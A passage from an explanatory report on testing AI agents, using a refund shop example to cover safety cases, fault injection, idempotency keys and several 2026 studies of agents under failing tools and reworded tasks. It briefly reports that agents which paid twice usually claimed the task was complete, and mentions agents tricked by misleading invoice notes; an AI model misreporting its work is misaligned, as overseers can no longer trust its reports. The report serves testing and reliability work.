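Nobody can establish the sixth claim, because a fraudster can always try another message. The shop should drop it and argue that a successful trick does limited damage. Under the first two claims, a fraudster who fools the agent gets back only what he paid and keeps the goods. He could repeat this with many orders, so the shop also needs a daily cap. The cap has to be higher than ordinary refunds, which come to about 13,000 dollars a day (10,000 refunds a month at an average of 40 dollars). With a cap of 20,000 dollars, he could take nearly 7,000 on an ordinary day before refunds stopped. The owner can then decide whether to accept that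 loss or send large or repeated claims to a person.

This argument is more useful than an overall pass rate because it shows which protection matters if another fails, and it makes missing evidence easier to see. If OpenAI had written a safety case for the April update claiming that ChatGPT does not encourage users' harmful ideas, somebody would have had to find evidence for that claim, and the A/B test would have been weak evidence. But a safety case can't include a harm that nobody has thought of, and its writers usually want the release to go ahead. Someone else should therefore look for missing claims and weak evidence. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

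A safety case also goes out of date when the system changes, so the shop has to reread the argument after each update, not just rerun its fixed tests. If the shop lets the agent read all customers' orders to trace lost parcels, every test of the refund limit will still pass, but the claim about customers' privacy will be false.

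## Agents tested with failing tools and reworded tasks

The refund shop's 50 saved tickets test the agent only with a working payment service and last month's messages, but the service can fail and next month's customers may word their requests differently. Developers can test how the agent handles failures with fault injection, which means deliberately making part of a system fail and watching how the rest responds. They put a layer of code between the model and its tools. The layer passes most calls through, but on a chosen call it can report a timeout, return half a list, reject a field name that worked yesterday, or refuse the request because the agent has sent too many.

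The right response to a failed tool call depends on the fault. After a brief overload, the agent should wait and try again. If it lacks permission, it should stop and tell somebody. Trying again is dangerous when the call moves money and may already have worked.

### One refund paid twice

On ticket 17, the shop owes a customer 40 dollars for her kettle. Suppose the payment service pays her, but its confirmation gets lost.

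| Step | Event | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent calls the refund tool for order W1042, 40 dollars | 0 |
| 2 | The service pays, but the shop never receives the confirmation | 40 |
| 3 | The tool reports a timeout | 40 |
| 4 | The agent repeats the call | 40 |
| 5 | The service pays again and confirms | 80 |

Both calls match the schema and stay under the 100-dollar limit. The trace contains one failure followed by one success, so a grader that reads only the trace would pass the agent. The test has to count payments in the payment service's own records.

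Xu (2026) explains in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that no guess is safe after a tool call times out. Retrying may repeat the action, assuming success may hide an action that never happened, and stopping leaves the outcome unknown. A rule that caps refunds at the order's total can fail if the refund tool records a refund only after confirmation, because a retry could then pay the customer twice. If the tool records the refund before sending it, the rule blocks a second payment, even when the customer needs it because the first never went through.

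The usual fix is an idempotency key, a label that the shop attaches to each payment. The service pays at most once per key and returns the original result for any repeat. The refund tool should create the key from the individual refund claim. If it used only the order number, a customer who returned two items in separate parcels would get only one refund.

Xu compared systems with and without such protection in 200 runs with crashes or repeated requests. The simpler systems repeated the action in 117 runs. A system that used keys, kept a lasting record of each attempt and checked the outcome after a crash never repeated it. When Xu switched off only the check after a crash, the system still never repeated the action, but in all 100 runs that crashed just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the shop, staff wouldn't know who had been paid after such a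 crash. Xu replayed saved model outputs, so the experiment tested the surrounding software and not how a live model reacts to a timeout.

### How current models handle an uncertain payment

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. Each task required the agent to make every action happen exactly once, and the grader counted every action that took effect. The table gives results for the six strongest models.

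| Fault | What the agent can learn by checking | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| The action worked but its confirmation got lost | That it worked | 0.5% |
| The request is still in progress after the timeout | Nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivers one request twice | The agent sees a normal success and has no reason to check | 74% |

The strongest models almost always avoid the double payment on ticket 17, because they look up the payment before trying again. Two weaker models repeated the action in 18% of such runs. Looking it up doesn't help when the payment is delayed, because the agent finds no payment and sends another, and then the original also goes through. GPT-6 Astra did best on this fault but still repeated the action in 25% of runs.

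Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Until a slow payment appears, the agent cannot tell it from a lost request. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must therefore sometimes pay twice when the request was only slow.

Keys prevent most of these repeats. When Li changed the services so that every such action accepted a key, the agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining repeats came from agents that sent no key the first time or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should therefore create the key and reuse it for every retry. In 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its closing message does not help find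 these errors.

### ReliabilityBench: failing tools and new wording together

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, January 2026) combined faults with reworded tasks. It used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each ran in two kinds of agent software. Each pairing of model and software ran every task twice at each combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, which made 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested particular faults.

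Light rewording replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the requirements. Medium rewording added irrelevant details, inserted corrections partway through the request and paraphrased it in full. The correct final state stayed the same, so the original grader still worked. In the runs with faults, about 15–20% of tool calls went wrong. The faults included timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), partial responses, changed schemas and out-of-date data.

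| Model | Original wording | Medium rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With medium rewording and faults together, Gemini's success rate was 84.0%. Rewording seems to have lowered success rates, since both models did worse with it and Gemini had 14 extra failures in 160 runs. But the runs covered only 20 tasks, and a few badly reworded ones could account for much of the drop.

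The effect of the faults is harder to judge. Half of the 160 runs behind Gemini's 96.9% included faults, but the paper also gives 96.9% as the rate without faults. Only 80 runs had neither faults nor rewording, and no whole number of passes out of 80 gives 96.9%. In the separate tests of particular faults, the agents passed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Gupta also claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest fall in the results is about 13 points.

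The score on timeouts is high because *ReliabilityBench* doesn't run the tool when it reports a timeout, so trying again is always safe. An agent that would pay the kettle refund twice could still get a perfect score. Li also criticizes fault tests for agents more generally because they measure whether the agent finishes the task but not whether a failed action took effect.

Both models were already old in January 2026, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. Li's September study is better evidence of how current models respond to failing tools, although it didn't reword the tasks.

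### Wrong values and unhelpful advice

A tool can also return a wrong value in the right form, such as a price of 55 dollars for the 40-dollar kettle. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, planting such values in some trials and explicit errors in others. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91% of trials but a wrong value in 59%. They also reported a problem in 27% of comparable trials where the tool had worked, so the 59% probably includes some false alarms.

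For two of the models, Kraishan added an instruction to check each tool result briefly, and it made no measurable difference. Most of the models tested were older or smaller than today's best, but the refund shop has no reason to rely on a model for this check. A domain verifier can compare the amount with the order database every time, provided it doesn't get the price from the faulty tool.

Advice on recovering from errors can lower an agent's success rate. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) injected faults while agents wrote reports and opened issues in GitLab, a real program for managing software projects. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder or advice listing the remaining steps. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 66% of runs with the reminder and 57% with the advice. In all 20 cases where it succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice,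 the agent had met a temporary rate limit and called no more tools after reading the advice. This may be because the advice ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked.

In a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the advice did worse than the reminder in 17 matched pairs of runs and better in none. A later study tested a revised version that also told the agent what had happened to its earlier calls. This version led to the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for the reminder. A team that adds recovery advice to a prompt should test it with faults, because the agent may never need it on a suite where nothing fails.

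### Right on every wording

Current models still show the inconsistency that the rewordings in *ReliabilityBench* were meant to find, even on very simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools, so the exam measures the consistency of the model alone, not of a whole agent.

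The researchers ran each question six times. Their strictest measure, which extends pass^k to variants, estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly in four runs each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Small differences between models on single tries became large on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, while GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

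Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few questions. If they were spread evenly, its strict score would be only about 70%. For each of the 12 best models, in most of the groups with any failure, the model failed only one question and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. A test suite that contained one randomly chosen question from such a group would miss the weakness three times out of four, however often it repeated that question.

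The 86% probably understates how consistent these models are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It would also be a hard standard for people to meet, since they answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and such errors matter little for an agent that handles refunds by text.

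### When a changed test is a different test

Good variants are hard to write. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups left after excluding questions that people found too hard, and they discarded 115 of those for faults such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. The refund shop could easily change a task by accident too. If somebody rewords "I sent back the kettle" as "I'm sending back the kettle", the shop may not have the kettle yet, and an agent that correctly waits for it will fail the test.

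*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each changed test against an "executable task contract" before the agent runs. The contract is code that lists the facts that must stay the same, the edits testers may make, the correct outcome and the acceptable ways of reaching it. A changed test is valid if its data are well formed, the edit is permitted, the task is still the same and the agent can still complete it.

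For ticket 17, the protected facts might be the order number, the amount, the card used for payment and the return of the kettle. The contract might let testers change the customer's message and switch off payment services.

| Change to ticket 17 | Valid test of the same task? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer adds a story about her holiday | Yes | The correct refund is the same |
| The customer asks for the money on another card | Yes | The policy still requires the original card |
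| The main payment service is down but an approved backup works | Yes | The agent can still pay the refund |
| The order record now names another card | No | The correct refund has changed |
| The order record has lost its amount | No | The data are no longer well formed |
| Both payment services are down | No | Nobody can pay the refund |

The last case is still worth testing, because a resilient agent should fail harmlessly. The test needs its own success criterion, such as the agent paying nothing and telling the customer that a person will follow up.

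Shahriyar and colleagues compared contracts with a common shortcut, which accepts a changed test if a program rates its text as similar enough to the original. On tasks such as paying an invoice, the shortcut accepted 75–100% of edits that changed the task, such as replacing the payee in the trusted record. It also rejected 24–45% of valid tests that added a misleading note to the invoice. A long note changes the text more than a new payee's name, but only the name changes the task.

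These errors can distort a safety result in both directions. With one similarity filter, a Mistral model appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks, but it showed the vulnerability on a valid test in only 26 of them. Using the contract alone restored valid tests that the filter had rejected and raised the number to 48. Good results on a fixed set of attacks also don't carry over to attackers who adapt.

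Another shortcut is to replay a saved solution and accept the changed test if the solution still works. In a separate set of 96 changed tests, 64 were valid, but the saved solution worked on only half of them because the other half required the backup route or a renamed tool. It also worked on 16 tests whose definition of success had changed.

A contract's usefulness depends on the decisions written into it. Of the same 192 tests, 64, 80 and 128 passed under three versions that differed in which routes they accepted and whether they protected the recipient. The experiments with agents used small models, and the user's request stayed fixed. The contract compares structured data, so it could catch a changed card number in the order record but not the difference between "sent back" and "sending back", and a person still has to read reworded messages.

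### Defects that only some models follow

Developers can find some faults in an agent's written instructions without running anything. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, and about two thirds of the skills had at least one. For example, the instructions for drawing charts required the data to be sorted first, but the example code didn't sort it.

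The researchers then built 49 tasks around such defects and ran three models on them, comparing the original skill with a repaired one in 441 pairs of runs.

| Model | Followed the defect and failed | Triggered the defect but succeeded | Gain in checks passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 27% | 13.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 22% | 8.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 56% | 2.3 points |

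The models read the faulty skill in 97% of runs, so the differences came from what they did next. The most harmful defects were promised behaviors that the code didn't implement, which accounted for 41 of the 97 failures in the first column of results. When the instructions and the code contradicted each other, the models usually noticed and worked around it.

The number of defects in a skill is therefore a poor measure of its risk. The failure rates are also higher than a typical user would see, because Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the defects and made them hard to avoid. But a defect that does no harm today may cause failures when a company switches to a cheaper model. Repairing a defect can also make the agent perform worse. Of the 103 pairs in which the agent failed the relevant checks with both versions of the skill, 28 had worse results with the repaired version.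 Correcting a sentence in the instructions is therefore a reason to rerun the regression suite, just as changing the model is.

### How rarely developers test this

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* examined 157 open-source projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, but tests with adversarial input in only 5.1%. Broader tests were more common, with 60.5% of projects having some security or safety tests and 49.7% having evaluations, benchmarks or similar tests of how the agent behaves. One project, for instance, tests that its browser agent can't open a blocked website. The study counted whether tests existed, not whether they worked, and did not count fault injection separately.

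*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that developers inspect their agents' traces while debugging but rarely turn what they find into automatic checks. A team that has just spent a day debugging a double refund already has most of what it needs to write a permanent test for it.

### Which of these tests belong in a regression suite

Developers can make injected faults repeatable by choosing them with a fixed seed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this to compare systems under the same faults, but its choice of faults depends partly on the step number. If a new version of the refund agent looked up one more thing before paying, the fault could hit a different call. Li instead attaches each fault to a particular kind of call, such as the first payment, which is better for comparing versions.

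The suite should also record whether the fault occurred, because a run that passes without the fault does not test resilience. In Kraishan's experiment, missing tools affected only 71% of the trials meant to include them, and renamed fields only 74%, because the agent sometimes never called the tool. Each test also needs several runs without faults for comparison. Kraishan found that two such runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time, so the fault may not be the cause when a run with a fault ends differently.

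| Test to keep | What it checks after every change | What a fixed version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Send the refund tool the same key twice, without a model | The shop pays once | Whether the real payment service handles keys in the same way |
| Add a 201-character tool name, like the kind of entry that stopped Lobstar Wilde | The agent still answers the next message | Other entries that could block a conversation |
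| Lose the confirmation of ticket 17's first payment | The agent and tool together pay once | Slower payments and faults on other calls |
| Return 55 dollars as the price of the kettle | The shop doesn't pay 55 dollars | Wrong values that nobody thought to plant |
| Reword ticket 17 in ten ways that a person has approved | The agent handles all ten | Wordings that customers invent later |

The first two tests lose the least value, because they mostly exercise ordinary code and give the same result each time. The other three involve the model, so they need repeated trials, and they become less informative if developers adjust the prompt until the agent passes. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that the questions don't end up in training data.

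Testing with a single fixed delay can make a safeguard look more reliable than it is, as Li's results on slow payments show. In one experiment, the original request always took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and a rule that made the software wait two minutes and check before allowing a retry worked in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a five-minute wait worked in only 67% of runs, and a one-hour wait in 84%. Offering keys worked in 92% without any such wait. A test suite that used only the 90-second delay would have made the two-minute rule look better than keys.

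The refund shop should therefore run its saved faults and rewordings after every change and try new ones before each release. If a new delay makes the agent pay a refund twice, the team can save the seed that produced the delay and add that exact case to the suite.
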